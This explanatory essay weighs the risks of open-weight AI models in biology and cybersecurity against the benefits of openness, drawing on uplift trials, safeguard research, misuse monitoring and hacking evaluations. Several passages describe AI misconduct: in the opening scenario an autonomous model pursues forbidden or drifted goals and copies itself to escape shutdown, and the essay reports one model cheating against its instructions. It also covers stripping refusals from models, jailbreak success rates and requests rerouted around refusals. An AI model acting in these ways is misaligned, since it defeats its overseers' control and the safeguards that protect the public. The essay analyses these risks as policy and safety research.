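A disaster may not require malice. The forum post argues that even if Anthropic learns to keep its own systems under control, many other people will run powerful open models with few or no such protections. The fear is that someone gives a model a goal, an internet connection and some money, then leaves it to work alone, and the model pursues the goal by means its user would have forbidden, or pursues a different goal it picked up in training. A careful operator would notice and shut it down, but a careless one might not be watching, or might have removed the safeguards because they slowed the work. If the model has copied itself to other computers by the time someone notices, switching off the first one won't stop it, and no developer can suspend an open model for everyone.

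Carelessness is much more common than the wish to kill, so *p* could be far higher for an accident than for an attack. Most accidents would presumably be small. A catastrophe would require a model that could do great damage and resist people's attempts to stop it. The post describes no incident in which an open model did this, and its argument depends on what future models will be able to do.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, answered a similar argument from the same writer. He expected closed systems to be so far ahead by 2028 that governments could use them to find a terrorist group using an open model, or at least limit the damage, though he said he was not confident of this. In the post, the writer replies that such protection would require something close to worldwide surveillance within about two years, and that closed models are not far enough ahead. A lead of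 a few months would support Kokotajlo's view only if progress became fast enough for those months to make an enormous difference.

Restricting access also doesn't rule out an accident at the developer. Bostrom recounts the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which American scientists expected a hydrogen bomb to explode with a force of 6 megatons. They had assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. The other contributed even more, and the force was 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. The scientists who made this mistake were among the best-resourced experts in the world, and they worked in secret. When fewer people handle a dangerous system, there are fewer chances for carelessness, but those people may be working with something much more powerful, and outsiders have less opportunity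 to find their mistakes.

Publishing a dangerous model could itself be an honest mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members all want what is best for everyone, and any of whom can take a certain action alone. Each member estimates whether the action would do more good than harm. If it would do more harm, the group avoids it only if every member realizes this, so the most optimistic member decides for all. Auctions have a similar problem, called the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

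In their model, each person's estimate is the action's true value plus a random error. Suppose publishing an AI model would do harm, with a true value of −1, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single developer would wrongly judge publication beneficial about 16% of the time. With four developers, the chance that at least one makes this mistake and publishes is 1 − 0.84^4, or about 50%. With ten, it is 82%. If five developers instead agreed to follow a majority vote, the chance of wrongly publishing would be about 3%, compared with 58% if each acted alone.

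Developers could reduce the problem even without a vote. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that each developer should estimate the action's value as if everyone else had judged it harmful, because one developer's decision changes the outcome only in that case. In one version of their model, each member of a group of four should act only if their estimate of the benefit is at least as large as the typical error in such estimates.

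Real developers differ from those in the model in two ways. First, they read much of the same research and may test for the same dangers, so they partly share the same errors. This makes it less likely that only one developer misjudges an AI system, but it also means a vote would correct fewer mistakes, because everyone may be wrong. Second, developers also want customers and influence, so a company that publishes a dangerous system may not have been trying to serve the common good.

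One of the paper's examples closely resembles an open release. In 1859 Thomas Austin, a landowner, had a dozen or two rabbits brought from England to Australia, saying that a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

But people who act alone sometimes do a great deal of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which exposed how badly the Vietnam War was going for the United States, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history might not have gone better if people had always deferred to the group. They suggest that people in the past were often too deferential for other reasons, and that the curse may have partly corrected for this. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply to their work,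 builds on this concession. The historical argument is weaker for model weights than for leaked documents, because a government can change a policy after a leak but a developer can't withdraw a published model.

A rule that lets any single body block a release has the opposite fault. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if an action requires everyone's consent, the most pessimistic member decides, and the group will too often reject good proposals. If five regulators each had a veto over publication, useful models would stay closed whenever one regulator was too fearful. This is a reason to prefer a majority vote to a veto, though it doesn't settle who should vote. They raise the possibility of including everyone the decision affects, which for AI would mean far more people than the developers.

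### The trust that Bostrom's remedies require

Bostrom uses "black ball" to mean a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks a general defence against black balls would require preventive policing effective enough to stop almost anyone from preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to make every government carry out that policing.

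Bostrom describes a hypothetical "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones that run continuously. AI systems examine the recordings and alert officers to anything suspicious, and the officers can question the wearer or send a drone. He calculates that watching the whole world population would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of global output. He notes that such a system could take years to build, while a dangerous discovery might give only days of warning, so governments might have to build it in advance and keep it on standby.

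The main objection is that people would have to place enormous trust in whoever runs the system, since a few bad officials could use it to do more lasting harm than most criminals do.

Bostrom acknowledges much of this. He writes that surveillance could protect despots from rebellion, that a world government captured by a bad ideology might permanently end political progress, and that building the system for later use risks "turnkey totalitarianism". To reduce the danger, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to consent before anyone can use it. He describes vulnerability as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, and leaves open whether it outweighs the reasons against them. His critics sometimes miss this. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, contained some loose wording on the point, which its writer admitted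 after a reader objected, while still rejecting Bostrom's narrower claim about surveillance.

Ćirković argues that expanding surveillance could increase the danger. He thinks totalitarian rule and ideology turn people into would-be destroyers, so more surveillance could enlarge the apocalyptic residual, which would then seem to justify still more surveillance. He calls this the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards kill her father and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. A novel is weak evidence about terrorists, and Ćirković doesn't estimate how large the effect is. He proposes deradicalisation instead, and a map of possible technologies that would let societies recognise dangerous ones early and avoid them. The map could help with known dangers such as new ways to enrich uranium, but it is less useful for general-purpose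 models, whose abilities often become clear only after training.

Keeping the weights of a few dangerous models private requires much less trust than the panopticon, and it resembles a more modest proposal in Bostrom's paper. He suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA for customers, rather than anyone being able to buy a machine that makes it. A hosted model works in much the same way. But this works only until someone else publishes an equally capable model, and open models have so far followed within months. To prevent that permanently, governments would have to agree on and enforce a worldwide rule, which would require some of the global governance that Bostrom's critics fear. A rule in one country could only delay it, though Bostrom thinks even a delay is valuable if protective technology arrives in the meantime.

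The forum post, whose writer generally supports open source, says nobody has proposed a way to deal with growing threats from open models other than something like global surveillance. That overlooks the partial measures Bostrom recommends in his own paper, such as tracking dangerous materials and equipment, checking the backgrounds of people who work in certain laboratories, monitoring outbreaks and improving air filtration. None of these would stop every attack, but air filters and early detection of disease would protect people whether the attacker used an open model, a stolen one or none at all.

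## How much does an open release add to the danger from biology?

Withholding a model protects people only to the extent that the model would have helped an attacker. A would-be attacker already has textbooks, search engines and hosted chatbots, so an open model adds only the help that these can't give him. The danger from that extra help is the *marginal risk* of the release. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) proposed six steps for estimating it, based on methods from computer security.

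### Compared with what?

| Step | What it requires in the case of biology |
|---|---|
| 1. Identify the threat | Say who would attack, how, and with what resources: a novice, a trained scientist or a state |
| 2. Existing risk | Establish what that attacker could do with the internet and other tools, without open models |
| 3. Existing defences | Establish what already stands in the way, such as checks on people who order DNA |
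| 4. Evidence of marginal risk | Compare the attacker's chances with an open model, with the internet alone and with a closed model |
| 5. Ease of defence | Ask how defenders could respond, including with the same model |
| 6. Uncertainty and assumptions | State what would change the answer, such as a much more capable model |

An open model adds little danger if people can easily get around the safeguards on an equally capable closed model, so Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that a closed release is safe.

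Kapoor and colleagues applied their six-step framework to seven earlier studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete. The 2023 biology study covered the threat and at least some of the existing defences, but not what attackers could do without open models or how much the models added. Two other studies had found that chatbots gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding information for a biological attack. The framework doesn't always support release. Kapoor and colleagues found considerable marginal risk in fake sexual images of real people, because open image models had made these much easier to produce and had already harmed victims. For biology, they found too little good evidence in early 2024 to judge whether the marginal risk was large or small.

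Small additions can also accumulate. Suppose each new open model raises an attacker's chance of success by a fifth over the previous one. A developer who compares each model only with the last can truthfully call every increase small, but after ten releases the chance is about six times what it was. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, make a related complaint about OpenAI, which compared its open model with those already available. They call this standard a "moving target".

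Still, comparing a new model with the previous one is useful, because withholding a model protects almost nobody if thousands of people already have an equally capable one. But if every developer reasons this way, nobody decides how much total risk to accept across all the releases. To address that, someone would have to measure each new model against a fixed point, such as what people could do with the internet in 2022, or set a level of ability above which developers need stronger safeguards before they publish.

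### The bird flu papers

About a decade before anyone worried about model weights, scientists argued over the same question when deciding how to publish research on a dangerous virus. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers often use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but rarely passed from one person to another. In December 2011 a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the findings without the details others would need to repeat the work.

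The board changed its mind in March 2012, after the teams revised their papers. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. Most members now thought the papers would not immediately enable anyone to do harm and could help countries recognise dangerous strains in birds. The original plan had also depended on giving the missing details to scientists with a good reason to see them, but governments had not found a practical way to do this. Both papers had appeared in full by the end of June.

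The board was estimating marginal risk, and its experts disagreed even though they had the complete text. An AI model is harder to judge because nobody can read everything it might tell people. A model can also explain a scientific paper to a beginner and answer follow-up questions, whereas the paper alone is useful mainly to readers who already have the training to follow it. The failure to find a workable middle way in 2012 suggests that sharing a dangerous model only with trusted researchers could be difficult too, although a company can let people use a hosted model without giving them a copy to pass on.

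### Novices in a laboratory

The largest test of whether AI helps beginners with real laboratory work took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off. Over 39 four-hour sessions, the participants used a harmless virus to attempt tasks that resemble the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them how, and they had to choose their own materials from a list.

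Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Chance could easily explain a difference that small. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding compared with 55%, and more of them reached 21 of the 22 intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI reducing success, making no difference or increasing it substantially. They also chose this analysis after the trial, when they knew how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

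The main comparison is imprecise because so few participants finished. Hong and colleagues had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish. They calculated that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. It therefore can't rule out a moderate benefit from AI, though it makes a very large one unlikely for people and models like those tested. As long as attacks are rare, multiplying every attacker's chance of success by 1.4 also multiplies the yearly chance of a disaster by about 1.4. The invented example in the previous section, in which AI made attackers a hundred times as likely to succeed, assumes a far larger effect than the trial suggests.

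Later models may help more. GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks of the study, and part of the trouble came from errors that a better model might not make, such as the models' often recommending the wrong materials. Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, presumably because people learn manual skills more easily by watching than by reading instructions. Participants' skill with AI also mattered, since 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

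The trial was easier than a real attack in one respect, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory and a stock of supplies, and did the steps as separate exercises. A real attacker could not count on any of this. The completion rates therefore probably overstate what a lone novice could do, but nobody knows whether AI would help more or less with the parts that the trial left out.

AI made much more difference to work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.6 to 6.9). They beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often scored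 higher alone than when novices used them. So novices could not draw out all the knowledge the models had, and they could turn little of it into finished laboratory work.

No published trial seems to have repeated the laboratory experiment with 2026 models. Tests of a chatbot alone may also miss part of the danger. The Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' industry body, which helped fund the laboratory trial, warned in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that models combined with specialised biological software may have abilities that don't show when evaluators test each separately.

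### Tests of open models

Before OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025, its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how they imitated a skilled attacker with a computing budget of over a million dollars. They first trained away nearly all of the model's refusals, then trained it further in biology and in searching the web.

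The altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on every biology test but one. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" level, at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered model generally beat the other open models, but by small margins. In tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it scored three to five points above a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing the model might add a little to the danger. They probably overstated the increase, because they did not give the rival models the same extra training. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model did not reach High.

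OpenAI was judging its own product, but it compared the model with both a fixed level and existing models, so its method could in principle detect a danger that built up over many releases. However, Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks, without comparable tests.

The reassuring result is also out of date. When OpenAI published gpt-oss, it was already treating a newer closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology as a precaution. In June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released an open model, GLM-5.2. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), puts the model's overall ability level with GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released about five months after ChatGPT Agent. Open models have therefore probably reached the level that OpenAI began treating as High in 2025.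 This is an inference from general ability, because CAISI's biology test measured only whether and how fully the model answered sensitive questions, not whether its answers were right.

GLM-5.2 answered such questions more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than other Chinese models. How often an open model refuses matters for casual users and for companies that host it unaltered, but much less for a determined attacker, who can remove the refusals or download a version that someone else has already altered. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reported that a search for a common name for such versions returned more than 8,000 results on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models.

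### Safeguards that might survive release

Some researchers have tried leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that an attacker who removes its refusals gains little. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) searched their training data for words related to biological threats and removed documents containing several of them. In another version, a second program reviewed some of the flagged documents and put harmless ones back. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents, and filtering added less than 1% to the cost of training.

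The filtered models did poorly on questions about dangerous biology, but filtering did not worsen their performance on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant text. The models withstood this training, whereas earlier safeguards, which developers add after a model is trained, had failed against less than a tenth as much.

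However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. None of the safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues tested stopped an attacker who both supplied such information and retrained the model. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is about 400 times larger. A much more capable model might work out some of what its developer left out of the training data. A mild filter may also achieve nothing. OpenAI roughly halved several biological data sets for gpt-oss, and Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on its performance in biology.

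Filtering also takes the knowledge away from vaccine researchers. A developer could train one model with it and one without, but doing so for a frontier model would be extremely expensive. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between AE Studio and Anthropic, presents a cheaper method. It adds small modules to a network, one for each sensitive subject, and trains the network so that most of what it learns about virology, for instance, ends up in the virology module. The developer can then delete that module from the copy it publishes and keep the full version for approved users.

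In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module removed about as much knowledge as filtering would have, and one training run replaced five. The method also worked better than filtering when labels were imperfect, which matters because nobody can correctly sort all the text used to train a large model. Roland and colleagues scored each model by how much training an ordinary model would need to predict text on the removed subject equally well. With labels on only half the data, the filtered model matched an ordinary model that was 85% of the way through its training, while the modular model matched one that was 60% of the way through. The modular model had therefore lost more of the subject, but not all of it.

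Roland and colleagues attacked their models with only about half a million tokens of retraining, a small fraction of what O'Brien and colleagues used, and they expect a stronger attacker to recover some of the knowledge. They also don't know whether the separation works in frontier models or survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Some subjects may overlap too much to separate, and the knowledge needed to make a vaccine overlaps heavily with the knowledge needed to make a weapon. Even a perfect method would help only if developers used it, because an attacker can choose any open model that still has the knowledge.

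### What Anthropic's monitoring caught

A company that hosts its own model can watch for misuse as well as try to prevent it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers misuse of Claude that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases of research that could support the development of biological weapons. The people involved were working scientists, and CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reported that Anthropic could not say they intended harm. In one 30-day period, the company found about 35 potentially concerning research efforts, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*.

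Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, describes two of the cases. In May 2026 a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed work would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but Anthropic linked the work to a military research institute. In the other case, a scientist exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning research on bird flu, including how it adapts to mammals and spreads through the air. The questions resemble those of the 2011 experiments, and again the work could help prevent a pandemic or cause one.

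If these scientists had run an open model on their institute's computers, the model's developer would have seen none of this. The authorities would have had to rely on other evidence, such as the grant application, orders for materials or information from a colleague.

Monitoring did not reliably stop the work, though. The chikungunya request came through an intermediary service that automatically sent requests Claude refused to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned under new identities. Filters kept the bird flu researcher from using the most capable models, but the researcher carried on with weaker ones. When one company's model refuses a request, the user may simply get the answer from another, and every capable open model adds to the alternatives.

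The cases also expose a gap in the research on marginal risk. The trials measured how much AI helps novices, and none of them shows how much it helps a trained scientist. Such a person may gain less from basic instruction but more from help with analysis and design, and has the practical skill that most of Hong's participants lacked. OpenAI also defines its High level in biology by the help a model gives novices. Business Today's *Claude AI was used in five cases linked to potential bioweapons research* quotes Anthropic as saying that its older safeguards aimed mostly to stop novices from recreating known weapons.

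In the study by Zhang and colleagues, about 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from 2025 models despite their safeguards, so an open model added little by answering freely. Anthropic has since restricted a wide range of biological questions in its newest models. As closed models become harder to misuse, an open model of the same ability gives attackers more that they can't get elsewhere. It also gives more to honest researchers whose work the restrictions block.

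Andy Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, says in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026) that only trusted researchers should have models this capable in biology, so that scientists working for Russia, China and North Korea can't use them. Companies could restrict hosted models this way, but that would hold those governments back only until an open model was as capable. The public can't check much of Anthropic's account because the company withheld the names of the institutions and countries.

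### Is defence slower than attack?

In his July post on Anthropic's website, Amodei contrasted a quick biological attack with a slow defence. His example of defence was Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply Covid-19 vaccines.

The history of Covid-19 vaccines mostly supports Amodei on defence. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. British and American regulators authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccines that December. The first people had protection in under a year, faster than Amodei's "multi-year" suggests, but at the end of 2021 fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received a dose. Trials, manufacturing and distribution took nearly all the time. Wider access to AI might speed up vaccine design, which was already fast, but would do much less for these later steps.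 The argument that open weights help defenders as much as attackers is therefore weak for vaccines.

His claim about attack is a forecast with much less evidence behind it. In the 2025 trial, novices were given a laboratory and supplies, and about 6% of them completed a simplified part of the work in eight weeks. Aum Shinrikyo failed with far greater resources, though without AI. Trained scientists could work faster, and future models may remove some obstacles, but no public experiment has shown a model enabling a quick attack with common materials.

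Even a slow attack could do enormous harm, because the attacker prepares in secret and a vaccine programme can't start until someone has identified the disease. Protection put in place beforehand matters most. Companies that make DNA can check their customers' orders, as Özcan and colleagues recommend, and hospitals can stockpile good masks. Masks and air filters work against many diseases, including natural ones, so nobody has to know in advance which is coming. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) asks governments to invest in making biological attacks harder to carry out.

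Such protection could make Amodei's comparison much less alarming, but it takes years to build, and open models trail closed ones by only a few months.

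## In computer security, does wide access help defenders or attackers more?

If wide access to powerful models helps defenders in any field, it should help them in computer security. A programmer can sometimes correct a software flaw in an afternoon, and automatic updates can deliver the fix to millions of computers within days, whereas vaccines take months to test and manufacture. But finding a flaw takes the same skill whether the finder wants to repair it or exploit it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that tools that detect vulnerabilities may help attackers too.

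Scholars of war call the relative ease of attacking and defending the *offence–defence balance*. This balance depends on the kind of attack and on who is attacking whom, so Harvard's Belfer Center warns against claiming that attackers have the advantage throughout cyberspace.

### When both sides search harder

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, asked what happens to the balance when attackers and defenders both invest more. One of their cases concerns *zero days*, flaws that attackers know about but the people responsible for the software don't. Suppose a program has *N* flaws, of which attackers find *A* and defenders find *D*, each searching at random. Defenders will have missed any particular flaw with probability (*N* − *D*)/*N*, so attackers can expect to hold this many zero days:

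*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

The table shows this calculation for a program with ten flaws when both sides search equally hard. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that defenders fix every flaw they find. The right-hand column shows the results if they fix only half.

| Flaws each side finds | Usable by attackers, if defenders repair all they find | Usable by attackers, if defenders repair half |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |
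| 2 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 |

When attackers and defenders both search more for software flaws, attackers gain at first because the two sides mostly find different ones. Once defenders have found more than half of the flaws, further searching leaves attackers fewer and fewer to exploit. But if defenders repair half or less of what they find, attackers keep gaining as searching increases. Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same reversal in a model of ground invasions, where a larger army eventually lets the defender cover the whole border.

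Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a better tool for finding flaws as equivalent to more effort by both sides. They think automation could help attackers at first, but would clearly favour defenders if it let them find most flaws in their software faster than programmers add new ones. Older figures suggest that software started far from that point. Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* reported a model of the market for flaws in which attackers' and defenders' discoveries overlapped by 9% in young software and only 0.8% in mature products.

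The overlap could be much larger if everyone searches with similar AI models. Suppose attackers and defenders each find five of the ten flaws. If they search independently, attackers will find an average of 2.5 zero days, the flaws that defenders missed. If the same model leads both sides to the same five, attackers will have none to use, provided defenders search first and fix what they find. This is a good reason to give defenders models at least as capable as those attackers have.

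In this model, restricting access is safer while the restriction lasts, provided the people with access are the ones who maintain the software. If restriction lets defenders find eight flaws while attackers find two, attackers can expect 0.4 zero days, compared with 1.6 when both sides find eight.

### The precedent of publishing flaws

Programmers were arguing about openness long before anyone released model weights. In the 1990s, software makers often ignored flaws that researchers reported privately. Some researchers began publishing the details to force a repair, and the makers complained that this helped criminals. The usual compromise is to tell the maker first and publish after a deadline. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws unknown to the software's maker, adopted a 90-day deadline in 2014.

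Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, explain why publishing software flaws often helps defenders. Attackers may well find a flaw without help. The software's maker can usually write a fix within weeks, the fix removes the flaw completely, and updates distribute it easily. Publication is more dangerous when defenders can't act on what they learn or when a fix spreads slowly. In 2003, for example, a researcher showed that someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building.

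Shevlane and Dafoe were responding to researchers who cited the precedent of publishing software flaws to argue for publishing AI models that write convincing text. They thought the comparison was weak because AI is often used to exploit social habits. When criminals imitated a chief executive's voice on the telephone, for example, they exploited people's trust in a familiar voice, which nobody can patch. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would harm security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

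A model that finds flaws in code is closer to the original precedent, because defenders can patch what it finds. But publishing its weights differs from publishing one flaw after warning one company. The model can search any program, including those in old devices that nobody maintains, and no maker gets a deadline to fix flaws before others can find them. Shevlane and Dafoe expect publication to give the most help to people who can use knowledge but couldn't have produced it. They note that published weights particularly help people who can't afford to train a model. Many criminal groups and many of their potential victims are in that position.

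Open-source code has a mixed security record. The programmer Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", but Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the OpenSSL encryption software, went unnoticed for about two years while much of the web relied on it, until two teams reported it within days of each other in 2014. In 2024 an engineer noticed that logins on his computer were taking half a second too long, and traced the delay to a backdoor in a widely used compression tool called XZ. Someone had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the tool's volunteer maintainer to plant it. The project's openness gave the attacker a way in, but also helped the engineer find the backdoor. Garfinkel and Dafoe describe the research as inconclusive on whether publishing source code mainly helps attackers or defenders.

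### Why weights are harder to repair

The programmers who repaired Heartbleed could identify the fault, a missing check on the length of a message, and fix it with a few lines of code. Nobody can find a fault in a model's weights this way. A single behaviour may depend on millions of weights that also serve other purposes. Changing that behaviour usually means retraining the model, which may alter other behaviours, and only further tests can show whether the change worked.

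With weights, "many eyes" mostly means many testers, which is still valuable. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, examined the published version of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and did not need Z.ai's permission. It found that the model repeatedly reproduced code from memory despite explicit instructions not to, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). But Irregular published this finding in October, about two months after the weights were released, and could only advise users to be careful.

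The "many eyes" argument is stronger when applied to other people's code. A volunteer with a capable model could check thousands of open-source programs that nobody has time to read, and their maintainers want the repairs.

### The tests of 2026

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models' hacking ability since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with earlier closed models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from those a data analyst might manage to those that usually require more than ten years' security experience. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched the best closed models from four months earlier. V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier.

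AISI also tested the models in a simulated company network, where a complete attack took 32 steps across about 20 machines. It estimated that an expert would need about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025.

The open models were also cheaper. At advertised prices, one long attempt on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Claude, though repetition won't help much if the model keeps getting stuck at the same step.

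These results could overstate or understate the threat. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-defended company would be harder to attack. On the other hand, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models. Its comparison also gives little evidence of whether open developers can match the closed models of April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps AISI had seen.

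The US government's CAISI likewise found GLM-5.2 about level with Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. But Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two companies that sell security tools, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 on par with leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws. Open models may have been closer to the frontier in these skills, which defenders need, than in turning a flaw into a working attack, though the evaluators used different tests.

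A joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 measured that last skill. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* describes ExploitBench, which uses 41 flaws in the part of Chrome that runs code from web pages and scores how far a model gets towards a working attack. The leading American models scored 76.2% and K3 scored 32.2%. GLM-5.2, which CAISI had considered the most capable open model in cybersecurity as of June, scored 24.4%. The American models gained full control of the target on 20 of the 41 tasks, and K3 on none. In the simulated network, K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps and finished the attack once in ten attempts. The American models averaged 28.5 steps.

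The evaluators switched off the American models' external filters to measure their full ability. The public gets those models with the filters on, while K3 helped with attacks without refusing, so the gap between them could be much smaller for a criminal than in the tests.

### GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026 Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, a model trained to find software flaws through practice in controlled environments. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported that, by Z.ai's own measurement, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai also claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws in real software, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet. It presented the release as help for defenders,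 writing that an open world "must also have an open shield".

Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights after a two-week delay for safety testing. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes Z.ai as saying that the model uses the same base as GLM-5.2 and that all the improvement came from later training. Another organisation with enough computing power and skill could therefore have tried to improve GLM-5.2 in the same way, using its published weights. A developer who tests only the finished model may miss what others could train it to do.

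Six weeks after the announcement, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported Anthropic's own tests and concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, could build complete attacks without human help. In April, Anthropic had given Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because it feared misuse. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily explain that difference. On a second, private test, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% of tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%, while Kimi K3 failed on all of them.

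In another experiment, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two publicly known flaws into a working attack on Chrome. This took eight hours of computing, 20 minutes of a person's attention and $20.40. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) cites a 2017 estimate that people needed about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working attack. The tasks differ, so the comparison doesn't measure how much faster a model is, but it suggests that skilled labour is becoming less of an obstacle.

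Simple methods got past GLM-5.3's refusals between 64% and 100% of the time but failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues conclude that GLM-5.3's release significantly increased the abilities available to attackers, though they acknowledge that defenders can benefit too.

GLM-5.3 had only caught up with a model from April. CAISI judged it the most capable open model for cybersecurity so far but about four months behind the leading American models, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. It completed 3 of Irregular's 13 attack scenarios at least once, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a similar but not identical assessment.

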